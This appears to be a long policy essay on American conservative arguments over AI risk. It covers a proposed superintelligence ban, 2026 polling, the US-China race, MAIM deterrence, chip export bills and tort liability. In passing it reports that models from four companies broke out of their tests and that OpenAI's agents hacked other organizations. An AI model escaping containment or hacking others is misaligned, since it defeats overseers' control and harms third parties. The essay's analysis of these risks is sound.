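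Supporters of a ban on superintelligence have also made their case to conservative students. The Buckley Institute at Yale planned a debate in April 2026 on the resolution "Superintelligence should be banned," according to the Buckley Beacon's *AI Safety Expert Argues Superintelligence Should be Banned* (2026). Dean Ball was due to oppose the resolution, but travel problems kept him from attending. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for the ban without an opponent, describing "very powerful companies" racing to build superintelligence.

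Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation opposes a ban in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), published in The Dispatch, a conservative magazine. He argues that the proposals rest on speculation and that a ban would stop scientific progress, weaken the economy and national security, and break with an American tradition of protecting the freedom to think and innovate. He prefers oversight, including audits and incident monitoring. Townhall's *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), a column published the day after the Dallas debate, also recommends regulation and security instead of a ban.

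Castro also wrote in December 2025 that current systems were "powerful tools, not autonomous threats". That claim became harder to defend after models from four companies broke out of their tests, though the incidents fell far short of a takeover. His preference for monitoring has held up better, since people know about those intrusions only because companies investigated and disclosed them.

A ban would be hard to enforce, and Castro's critics have to address that. The statement concerns AI that would outperform humans at all cognitive tasks, and nobody can be sure in advance which training run will produce it. Governments would therefore have to forbid or closely inspect a wide range of ordinary research. They would also have to do this abroad, so Bannon, a nationalist, has endorsed a policy that may need an international authority. A slowdown or a rule for the largest projects would interfere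 with less research, but it would have the same problem to a lesser degree.

### September 2026

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, 27, quit a lucrative job at Anthropic, which he believed was building something that could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Nicastro recounts in The American Conservative that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment work and stayed at the company, called Coxon "correct" and put the chance of human extinction above 10%.

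A few days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked companies to cooperate voluntarily in slowing the growth of AI capabilities, and governments to regulate. He warned that otherwise people risked economic disruption, devastating cyber and biological attacks, and losing control of AI systems entirely. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who is usually skeptical of regulation, supported the idea. Nearly 1,400 other employees of frontier AI companies also backed a slowdown.

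On Monday, September 14, President Trump answered on Truth Social that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one. In further posts he called AI risk a "HOAX" spread by "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause". Officials at the Pentagon, some Republicans in Congress and executives at Palantir took up his message.

The Pro-Human Assembly met in Washington the next day, with Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders as its main speakers. That afternoon PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as "slamming into political intransigence". But not all Republicans in Congress agreed with the president, and Josh Hawley and the Senate leader, John Thune, worked on bills. Two weeks after the "hoax" posts, Trump announced a voluntary safety accord with several of the companies.

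In his reply, Trump asks conservatives to trust one man's judgment. That should worry anyone who fears concentrated power, because a later president may be neither strong nor smart. He also doesn't address Coxon's description of what the machines might do.

Others on the right had a more serious reply, that companies warn about AI because the warnings benefit them. Thierer had long suspected the companies of wanting rules that keep competitors out, and David Sacks had accused Anthropic of crying wolf over Mythos. Amodei's proposal gives this suspicion some support, because Anthropic already had some of the strongest models and a slowdown that applied to everyone could help it stay ahead.

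The suspicion explains Coxon's resignation much less well. It also fits the 1,400 employees poorly, since many of them probably own shares that would lose value if growth slowed. Thayer and Sacks both distrust Amodei, but Thayer thinks his product is too dangerous to leave to him, while Sacks thinks he has exaggerated the danger. The details of the rules Amodei supports would be a better guide than his motives, including whether those rules would cost Anthropic as much as they would cost a smaller rival.

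### What Republican voters think

Reuters and Ipsos polled Americans from September 17 to 20, just after the dispute. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) reports that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% said slowing AI development would be good. These figures cover people of all parties. Ipsos' *Latest U.S. opinion polls* (2026) shows that Trump's approval among Republicans in the same survey was 73%, down from 86% in January. AI is unlikely to be the cause, because Republicans' approval of his record on the cost of living had fallen much further, from 70% to 44%.

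The most direct evidence of Republicans' views on AI itself is *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16. Respondents could answer "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" with safety, innovation or not sure. Republicans chose safety over innovation by 73% to 18%, and Democrats did so by 80% to 10%. On Trump's handling of AI policy, 40% of Republicans approved, 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. Since 77% approved of his overall performance, many Republicans who supported him in general did not approve of his AI policy. The margin of error was 4 points for the whole sample and wider for Republicans alone.

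The word "safety" is vague, and a parent might choose it while thinking of chatbots. An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, taken from September 24 to 28, included a question closer to loss of control. Ortutay and Sanders reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) that about 8 in 10 adults, including most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. The parties differed more over speed, with about half of Republicans and about three-quarters of Democrats saying AI was developing too fast. Republicans also cared more about economic growth and competing with China.

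Republicans were also less alarmed. In an Economist/YouGov poll from September 18 to 21, 29% of them called the risks of AI very serious, against 53% of Democrats, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. In 2023, 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals were concerned that AI could end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* now puts those figures at 44% and 61%. So either Bannon, Allen and the others have not made conservatives more afraid of extinction over three years, or other people have reassured conservatives enough to offset their influence. Still, a president who calls this fear a hoax is contradicting a large share of conservatives.

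*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University poll released on September 30, found that Americans were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents (33%). This is closer to Ball's ranking than to Allen's. Still, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Only 24% had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies.

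Politico's *Poll* (2026) found in May that only 13% of people who voted for Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI, while about three in four wanted strict regulations or broad principles. A ban has less support than a slowdown. CBS News' September poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, and 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents would stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety.

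Neither party has gained much from this. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported on September 15 that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small lead on which party voters trusted more with AI. Two weeks later, AP-NORC found that about 4 in 10 adults trusted neither party. By October 7, most voters thought both the administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly, according to another Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

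### Money, the midterms and the politicians

The Straits Times reports that some of the biggest personal donations to MAGA Inc., a committee supporting Trump, in 2025 came from people who run or invest in AI companies. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, together gave it $25 million. They also helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict AI regulation and said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its other backers include Marc Andreessen's investment firm and Joe Lonsdale, Allen's opponent in Dallas. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who favor AI safeguards. Most Republicans who received pro-safety money lost in the November midterms, but it was a bad year for their party, so it is still unclear whether such money helps Republicans.

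Public choice theory offers one reason why Republican politicians have been slower than their voters to support AI safety. A voter who wants AI safety also cares about prices, immigration and the war in Iran, but has only one vote. Politicians may also sincerely believe that speed matters more. Representative Jodey Arrington of Texas said on September 26 that the country should err on the side of innovation, citing the need to beat China (Foxhall and Dey, 2026, *U.S. should err on the side of AI innovation, U.S. Rep. says*).

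The officials who want safeguards mostly ask for less than the writers' arguments would justify. Hawley's bill with Richard Blumenthal would have the government test advanced AI, which addresses the distrust of companies but would not stop anyone from making a successor to man if it passed the tests. Trump's position is harder to match with any written argument. On September 29, the day he announced the accord, he told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the thing Bannon wants to prohibit.

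## How does rivalry with China shape the case for speed and for export controls?

Representative Jodey Arrington put innovation first because he wanted to beat China. Someone who thinks AI could kill millions may still want America to build it first, for the same reason. Many of the physicists who built the atomic bomb reasoned this way about Germany.

### The argument for speed

The argument for speed assumes that AI will decide the balance of power between countries and that China will keep developing it whatever the United States does, so an American pause would hand China the lead. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, took the first assumption for granted when he said at a December 3 hearing that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*,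 2026). A 2026 AEI essay has the argument's conclusion as its title, *Losing the AGI Race to China Would Be Bad*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can.

Kriti Upadhyaya of the Heritage Foundation defends the second premise in *AI: Why We Can't Stop (but Must Steer)* (Upadhyaya, 2026). She thinks the economic and military incentives are too strong for anyone to stop AI, and that America's adversaries "will not slow down". She still wants the United States and India to agree on capability thresholds above which a model would have to pass rigorous safety tests, and to do so before AI systems become too autonomous to govern.

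Upadhyaya would also protect open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This fits badly with her premises, because China can download them too and so quickly erase any lead they provide.

Her position shows that the race with China is a much stronger argument against a pause than against a testing law. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that the effect of safety rules on the race is so small that "even the sign is uncertain". If American companies had ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones and testing used 1% of it, they would still have 9.9 times as much. AI companies nevertheless cite the race when they ask Washington to scrap state regulation or give them access to copyrighted data, according to The Wire China.

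Both premises have critics. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that Americans may have misread what China wants from AI. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, for example, was mostly about spreading AI through industry, schools and government offices. But this weakens the argument less than it seems to, because Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, says he is trying to build AGI, and a government that wants AI in every factory has little reason to stop him.

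The pseudonymous writer Gwern raises a more awkward challenge in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* by asking what happens after America wins. If America builds AGI a year or two before China, it can use that time to stop China from catching up, which might mean war, or it can let China catch up. Gwern asks people who favor a race to state their exit plan plainly.

### A payoff table

The argument also assumes that whoever builds the most powerful system will control it. A simple game shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose the United States and China each choose whether to race or hold back. A country gains 10 points for a clear lead and loses 10 for falling behind. If both race, neither gets a lead and both score 0. If both hold back, each scores 2 for the money and worry it saves.

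Now suppose that each country would lose 100 points from an uncontrolled system, whoever built it. A country that races alone can be careful, so the chance of losing control is 5% and each country loses 5 points on average. If both race, they take less care, so the chance is 20% and the average loss is 20 points each.

| Who races | Scores if nobody can lose control (US, China) | Scores with the risk included (US, China) |
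|---|---|---|
| Both | 0, 0 | −20, −20 |
| Only the US | 10, −10 | 5, −15 |
| Only China | −10, 10 | −15, 5 |
| Neither | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Without catastrophic risk, America does better by racing whatever China does. Once that risk is included, America loses 20 points by racing against a China that won't stop and 15 by holding back. The premise that China won't stop, which was the best reason to race, therefore becomes a reason to hold back. If China did hold back, America would still do slightly better by racing, with 5 points instead of 2.

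By these scores, racing a determined rival is worthwhile only if it adds less than 10 percentage points to the chance of disaster, and racing a rival that holds back is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below 8%. Free-market writers who think loss of control is close to impossible can therefore accept the race argument.

A hawk who takes the danger seriously can also use different numbers. If Chinese domination would be half as bad as an uncontrolled AI, falling behind means a loss of 50 points, and America should race unless racing adds more than 50 percentage points to the risk of losing control. Or a Chinese company racing alone might be careless and have a 15% chance of losing control. America should then join the race, because doing so would add only 5 percentage points to the risk.

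Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a fuller model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which each team decides how much to skimp on safety. In the model, adding teams tends to make disaster more likely. More surprisingly, telling teams how far the others have got also tends to raise the risk, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to skimp on safety to catch up.

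### Aschenbrenner's lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took loss of control seriously and still wanted America to race. In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He expected AI systems to then take over AI research and make a decade of progress in a year or less. He thought that people could learn to control the resulting systems, but that nobody yet knew how, and that a great deal could go wrong during such rapid progress.

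His solution was a long lead, because a country two years ahead can stop for six months to work on control and still finish first, while a country two months ahead has no time for safety. He therefore wanted AI companies to guard their secrets far better against Chinese spies. He also expected the government to take charge of the most advanced work by 2027 or 2028, in something like the Manhattan Project.

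In the table's terms, Aschenbrenner argued that a long American lead would lower the 20%. That is plausible only if the leader uses the lead to work on safety. Officials who have said for years that losing is not an option may find it very hard to stop for six months while their rival catches up.

Aschenbrenner was right that the government would want control of AI. By late 2026 it had tried to get control by threatening Anthropic over a contract and improvising a ban on two models, rather than through a national project. A comfortable American lead over China is less certain. Upadhyaya cites Stanford's 2025 AI Index as evidence that Chinese models were still closing the gap in quality.

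### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, gave a different reason why an American Manhattan Project would be dangerous. They argued that no government could hide a project that size, and that China would respond if its rival tried to build a machine capable of dominating it.

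"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that China would sabotage an American project to dominate AI, as America would sabotage a Chinese one. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A threatened country could start by spying, then covertly interfere with a training run, then launch cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centers. If both sides know this, neither has much to gain from a bid for dominance.

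Hendrycks and his coauthors thought this was already roughly the situation, and wanted governments to make the standoff more stable. They wanted each side to say clearly what would provoke it, build data centers away from cities, and let the other see enough to know that neither was about to pull far ahead. They also wanted governments to track AI chips much as they track uranium, so that terrorists could not get them.

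One advantage of MAIM is that it doesn't require rivals to trust each other. It would also address the risk of losing control of AI, because a country that feared a rival would lose control of its AI would have as much reason to attack as one that feared the rival would keep control.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, among others, have questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons. Unlike a missile launch, a dangerous training run may look much like an ordinary one from outside. China might mistake a routine American project for a bid for dominance and start a war, or it might miss a real bid and so fail to deter it. Sabotage may also achieve little, because engineers can repair a data center or restart from a saved copy of the model.

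American conservatives have their own reason to dislike the idea. Because the deterrence is mutual, the United States would have to leave its own laboratories open to Chinese sabotage. Many on the right hated the same vulnerability under nuclear deterrence, and Ronald Reagan proposed missile defenses in 1983 partly to escape it.

### Treaties

A treaty could get both countries to hold back without threats. Thierer and Keegan McBride argued against this approach in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (Lawfare, January 2025). The usual objection is that such treaties restrain only the countries that keep their word. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous germ-weapons program. AI looks even harder to inspect, since a laboratory can copy a finished model onto a few disks. A democracy with a free press would also find it harder to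 cheat than China would.

Going by the payoff table, this objection holds if governments think the risk is low. At a 5% risk, a country that cheats while the other holds back scores 5 instead of 2, so the treaty needs inspectors. But if both governments believed that even a country racing alone had a 10% chance of losing control, a cheat would expect to score 0, and each would hold back out of self-interest. Agreement may therefore depend less on trust than on whether both governments believe in the danger. Trump's dismissal of AI risk is an obstacle to agreement whatever China's leaders think.

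Inspection may be feasible for the largest AI projects. The biggest American data centers now draw a gigawatt of power and hold hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, and a building like that is hard to hide from satellites. But a treaty limited to the largest projects would leave smaller ones unwatched, and better methods may let a smaller project do what only a large one can do today.

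Swanson and Richards complain that some people who fear AI want global governance through an alliance between the United States and "Communist China". Bryan Caplan's warning about world government applies much more to a permanent global authority with power over every country's computers than to a bargain between two governments that either could withdraw from.

### How chip controls work

If China won't agree to slow down, America can try to slow it down anyway. Chips are the obvious place to start, because few companies can make good ones. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, with machines from ASML in the Netherlands and a few other suppliers.

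The United States first restricted sales of the best chips to China in October 2022. The rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so the government can block shipments from Taiwan to China. Exporters apply for a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which consults other departments.

The main test is a score that officials calculate by multiplying the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. A data-center chip that scores 4,800 or more needs an export license for China. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The company's Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer, score more than twice as high.

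Any threshold like this gives engineers a reason to design around it. The 2022 rules also depended on how fast chips exchange data with one another, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which calculated as fast as its best chip of the time but exchanged data more slowly. Officials closed that gap in 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but has very fast memory, which is useful for running a finished model. The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Officials struggled to say in advance which property of a chip mattered, as Friedrich Hayek might have predicted.

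Chinese companies can also get around the rules by smuggling. At the December 3 hearing, Jensen Huang of Nvidia said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them. Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Nvidia stopped supplying in June 2025. Huang said that during inspections of Megaspeed's data centers "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes", though he did not believe the company had sent chips to China.

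Nobody knows how many chips reach China despite the controls, but the number may be large. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, on a smuggling case that the Justice Department valued at $2.5 billion. That is slightly more than Nvidia's licensed sales of comparable chips to China in one quarter of 2026.

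A Chinese developer can rent chips instead of acquiring them. Scott cited reports that Chinese companies were using advanced American chips remotely in data centers in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. They can also buy Chinese chips, mainly from Huawei, or save computing power by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

### Hawks, exporters and free traders

Hawks want tighter export controls. Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, compares advanced chips to weapons. He thinks Congress should review chip sales as it has reviewed foreign arms sales since 1976, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. AEI's *Our AI Race with China* quotes a witness who likened selling China the best chips to "selling rockets to the Soviets during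 the space race".

Some hawks also want rules for American companies. At the same House hearing, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute asked for security standards at frontier AI laboratories, a task force against distillation, and money for the government's AI testers. Such rules follow from the comparison with weapons, because if a model is valuable enough to keep from China, its developer should have to secure it.

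David Sacks and Huang have argued that America is safer if the world depends on its chips. On this view, Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's chips will keep buying them, the profits will pay for American research, and Huawei will have fewer customers. Huang warns that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News reports in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

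The two sides disagree partly because they expect different things from AI. The Wire China describes the Trump administration as more skeptical about AGI than its predecessor and more concerned with getting the world to use American technology. Competing for market share makes sense if AI is an ordinary industry, but if AGI is a few years away, it matters much more who has computing power in the meantime, and a customer who depends on American chips still has a lot of it.

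Selling chips to China also gives America leverage only if China is willing to depend on them. In 2025 Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip, which suggests they mean to build up domestic chipmakers whatever America sells.

Free traders, at Cato and elsewhere, presume that people may trade across borders unless the government has a very good reason to stop them. An export license is the kind of "mother, may I" rule that Thierer deplores, and some conservatives, oddly, reject licenses for AI models but demand them for chips. But free traders have long accepted an exception for defense. Adam Smith supported the Navigation Acts, which kept foreign ships out of much of Britain's trade, because he thought defense "of much more importance than opulence". Free traders therefore have to decide whether a particular chip falls under the exception.

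Public choice theory gives free traders a better argument. A license to sell to China is worth billions of dollars, so companies will spend heavily to influence whoever grants it. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against one of Banks's bills. The administration also arranged to collect 25% of the value of H200 sales, which gave the government a reason to approve them that had nothing to do with security. It routed the chips through the United States and charged an import tariff on them, probably because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

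Some opponents of new export controls are motivated by concern for American industry rather than by free-trade principles. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt urged Congress to keep new controls out of the annual defense bill to avoid harming the American chip industry. His reasoning is closer to Huang's concern for a national champion than to Smith's concern for consumers.

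### From the H200 to the defense bill

For years both parties agreed on restricting China's access to the best chips. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) argues that the Trump administration "upended that consensus". After meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications case by case, subject to security conditions. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) attributes the decision partly to months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

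Republicans in Congress had already tried to limit such sales. In 2025, the Senate passed Banks's GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia lobbied against the act with the White House's support, and negotiators removed it from the final defense bill. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) says the January rule on the H200 adopted the act's core principles.

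Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House on December 18, 2025, after Trump had approved the H200. Sacks opposed it, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026), but Mast's committee passed it on January 21. The House version covers chips based on how fast they move data as well as how fast they calculate. PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act* lists, among other limits, a combined 1,700 gigabytes a second. The H20's memory alone runs at about 4,000, so the bill would cover that chip, which Nvidia had designed to fall outside the old test.

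Banks led a version in the Senate. FDD Action, a hawkish advocacy group, endorsed it in April in *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), and liked that it would speed up sales to allies as well as restrict sales to adversaries. In July, senators added the bill and two others to a draft of the defense bill, and negotiators cut the Banks bill's proposed ban on Blackwell sales from two years to 18 months, according to *Tech: Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

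| Bill | Main effect | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | American buyers get advanced chips first | Passed the Senate in 2025, then left out of the final defense bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months; gives Congress 30 days to block other licenses; restricts remote access | Leaders have agreed to put it in the defense bill |
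| Chip Security Act | Makes exporters track where advanced chips go | Leaders have agreed to put it in the defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines; gives allies 150 days to match American controls | Leaders have agreed to put it in the defense bill |

Scott's approval on December 3 removed the last obstacle to including the three remaining bills in the defense bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that he had not signaled support for them before. The measures will probably become law, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but Congress has not yet voted on the final text.

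By then Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 to China anyway. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. In November it told investors that it had stopped shipments and planned no more. Reuters reports that the company gave no reason. Huang had resigned as chief executive a few days earlier in a scandal that included his relationship with a former head of Megaspeed.

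The scandal seems to have changed how some Republicans talk about business. Scott asked whether anyone could trust American companies with the country's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight". The phrase resembles Tyler Cowen's "perpetual interference", though Cowen was talking about AI developers and wanted officials to intervene lightly. Scott's committee also authorized a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department grants the licenses, in case he did not appear on December 17, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*.

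### Have the controls slowed China?

Some of the best evidence that export controls constrain Chinese AI companies comes from Liang of DeepSeek, a Chinese executive with no reason to flatter American policy. He told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Brookings also finds that American models clearly lead on most tests and that Chinese companies, especially startups, are short of computing power.

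However, Brookings blames China's chip shortage on limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Even without controls, Alibaba would have needed much more money to buy as many chips as Microsoft. The two causes are hard to separate, because a company that cannot buy the best chips has less reason to raise money for them.

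DeepSeek is also the best example for critics of the controls. In January 2025 it released a model that came close to the best American ones, built on a system it had trained on about 2,000 H800s, chips Nvidia designed to satisfy the 2022 rules. Critics conclude that Chinese engineers learned to be efficient because chips were scarce. Supporters reply that the government should never have allowed Nvidia to export those chips, and that DeepSeek would have done even better with more of them.

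Both could be right, since the controls have never been tight. Nvidia legally sold China weaker chips, smugglers supplied stronger ones, and Chinese developers rented others abroad. The record since 2022 is consistent with the view that these loose controls have held Chinese companies back somewhat, perhaps by months. It doesn't show what a real blockade would do, or how fast Huawei would have grown without the controls.

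### Leads and catastrophes

Export controls could reduce the risk of misuse fairly directly. Upadhyaya notes that Chinese models have gained on American ones, especially in open and semi-open forms. Once a company releases a dangerous model openly, a terrorist can download it, remove its safeguards and run it without anyone watching. If a shortage of chips delays such a model by a year, defenders have another year to fix software or stockpile vaccines. But the controls don't slow open models from American companies, and the delay helps only if defenders use the extra time.

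The effect of export controls on the risk of losing control of AI is less clear. If the controls lengthen America's lead, American companies could slow down without falling behind, as Aschenbrenner hoped. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a slower pace in September, and EconoTimes reports that he also opposes selling China powerful chips or the machines to make them. Without the controls, a slowdown would give up more of America's lead.

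Most of the politicians who support the export controls want only to preserve America's lead over China. Mast says America "must win the AI arms race", and the Senate's AI OVERWATCH bill would direct the Commerce Department to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The bills' main provisions would not require any American company to test a model or stop a training run. If companies use the time this lead gives them to build more powerful systems sooner, the controls will not have made loss of control any less likely.

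Export controls might even raise the risk. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that competition between the United States and China has delayed an international agreement on AI safety. Chinese officials who think America is trying to cripple their industry may see a proposal to slow AI development as another attempt. And if the controls push China into making all its own chips, America will know less about how many chips China has and will no longer be able to cut off the supply.

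The Chip Security Act may turn out to be the most useful of the bills for safety, although its sponsors wrote it to catch smugglers. Any agreement to limit the largest AI projects would need a way to find them, and knowing where the advanced chips are would help. Hendrycks and his coauthors wanted to track chips for much the same reason. Nvidia already has tracking software, called Fleet Intelligence, and Faisal reports that Nvidia will require some foreign cloud companies to use it. Free traders may dislike a device that reports on its owner to Washington. China would probably refuse to buy such chips, though it might accept them under a treaty that let it track American chips in return.

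## Can liability law deter a catastrophe?

Export controls block a sale before it can do any harm, whereas liability law allows the sale and makes the company pay if somebody gets hurt. Free-market writers usually prefer liability because inventors don't need permission and companies owe damages only if they cause harm.

They also tend to prefer courts to agencies, because an industry can't easily capture every judge and jury that might hear a case. Friedrich Hayek admired the English common law because judges had built it case by case, without anyone designing the whole. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, made a similar point to senators on September 30, praising "the genius of the centuries-old common law system", which can apply old principles to new situations (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

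Liability also leaves decisions about safety to the people who know most about it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gave a rather Hayekian reason for relying on lawsuits in an interview with Filan (2024), *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, though he is not one of the free-market writers. He said that even the leading companies don't know how to make an advanced system safe, so a government can't prescribe the steps. A company that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to find those steps itself, even if the best one is to wait six months for better tools.

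### What a plaintiff has to prove

Tort law covers most private lawsuits over harm, apart from broken contracts. Under its ordinary rule, negligence, the plaintiff must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that this is hard with AI because the plaintiff would have to name a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and under current law "don't build it" doesn't count.

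Under strict liability, a defendant pays even if it was careful. Courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and can do great harm even when done carefully. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an article in the magazine Noema, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, and argues that developing frontier AI belongs with them. Porcaro (2026) made the same case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, after OpenAI's agents hacked other organizations in July. Applying the doctrine to software would be a big extension, and a judge would have to approve it.

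Product liability makes companies pay for injuries caused by defects in their products, which may be manufacturing errors, bad designs or missing warnings. A court has allowed product liability claims against the company behind the chatbot Character.AI by treating its language model as a product and not a service, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*. George Mason University (2026) quotes a Politico writer who called the decision AI's "Big Tobacco Moment". The decision may help plaintiffs less than that suggests, because in many states those who claim a design was bad must show that a reasonable alternative existed, which is close to what makes negligence hard to prove.

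A successful plaintiff receives compensatory damages, which are meant to make up for the injury. Courts can add punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter others, but normally only when the defendant acted with malice or recklessness.

### The judgment-proof problem

A court can order a company to pay $5 trillion, but it can't collect money the company doesn't have. Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay "judgment-proof". In "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analyzed how this affects safety.

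Suppose a company spends *x* on precautions, and *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises. If the accident would do damage *D*, society wants the company to choose the *x* that minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*)*D*.

But a company with assets *A* can't lose more than *A*, so even under strict liability it minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*) min(*D*, *A*).

If the company can afford the damage, the two formulas are the same. Otherwise, the company acts as if the accident would do only *A* of damage, and takes too little care.

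In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball imagines that somebody uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. The company would therefore weigh only 16% of the harm. To see how much difference this makes, suppose the chance of such an attack starts at 0.8%, and each $1 billion of precautions halves that chance.

| Total spent on precautions | Chance of the attack | Expected loss the last $1 billion saves society | Expected loss it saves the company |
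|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.4% | $20 billion | $3.2 billion |
| $2 billion | 0.2% | $10 billion | $1.6 billion |
| $3 billion | 0.1% | $5 billion | $0.8 billion |
| $4 billion | 0.05% | $2.5 billion | $0.4 billion |
| $5 billion | 0.025% | $1.25 billion | $0.2 billion |
| $6 billion | 0.0125% | $0.63 billion | $0.1 billion |

Society would want the company to spend $5 billion, which would bring the risk down to 1 in 4,000. The company stops at $2 billion, because another billion would save it only $800 million. That leaves the risk at 1 in 500, eight times as high. And once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the company, Noema notes, its owners have no financial reason to care how much bigger it gets.

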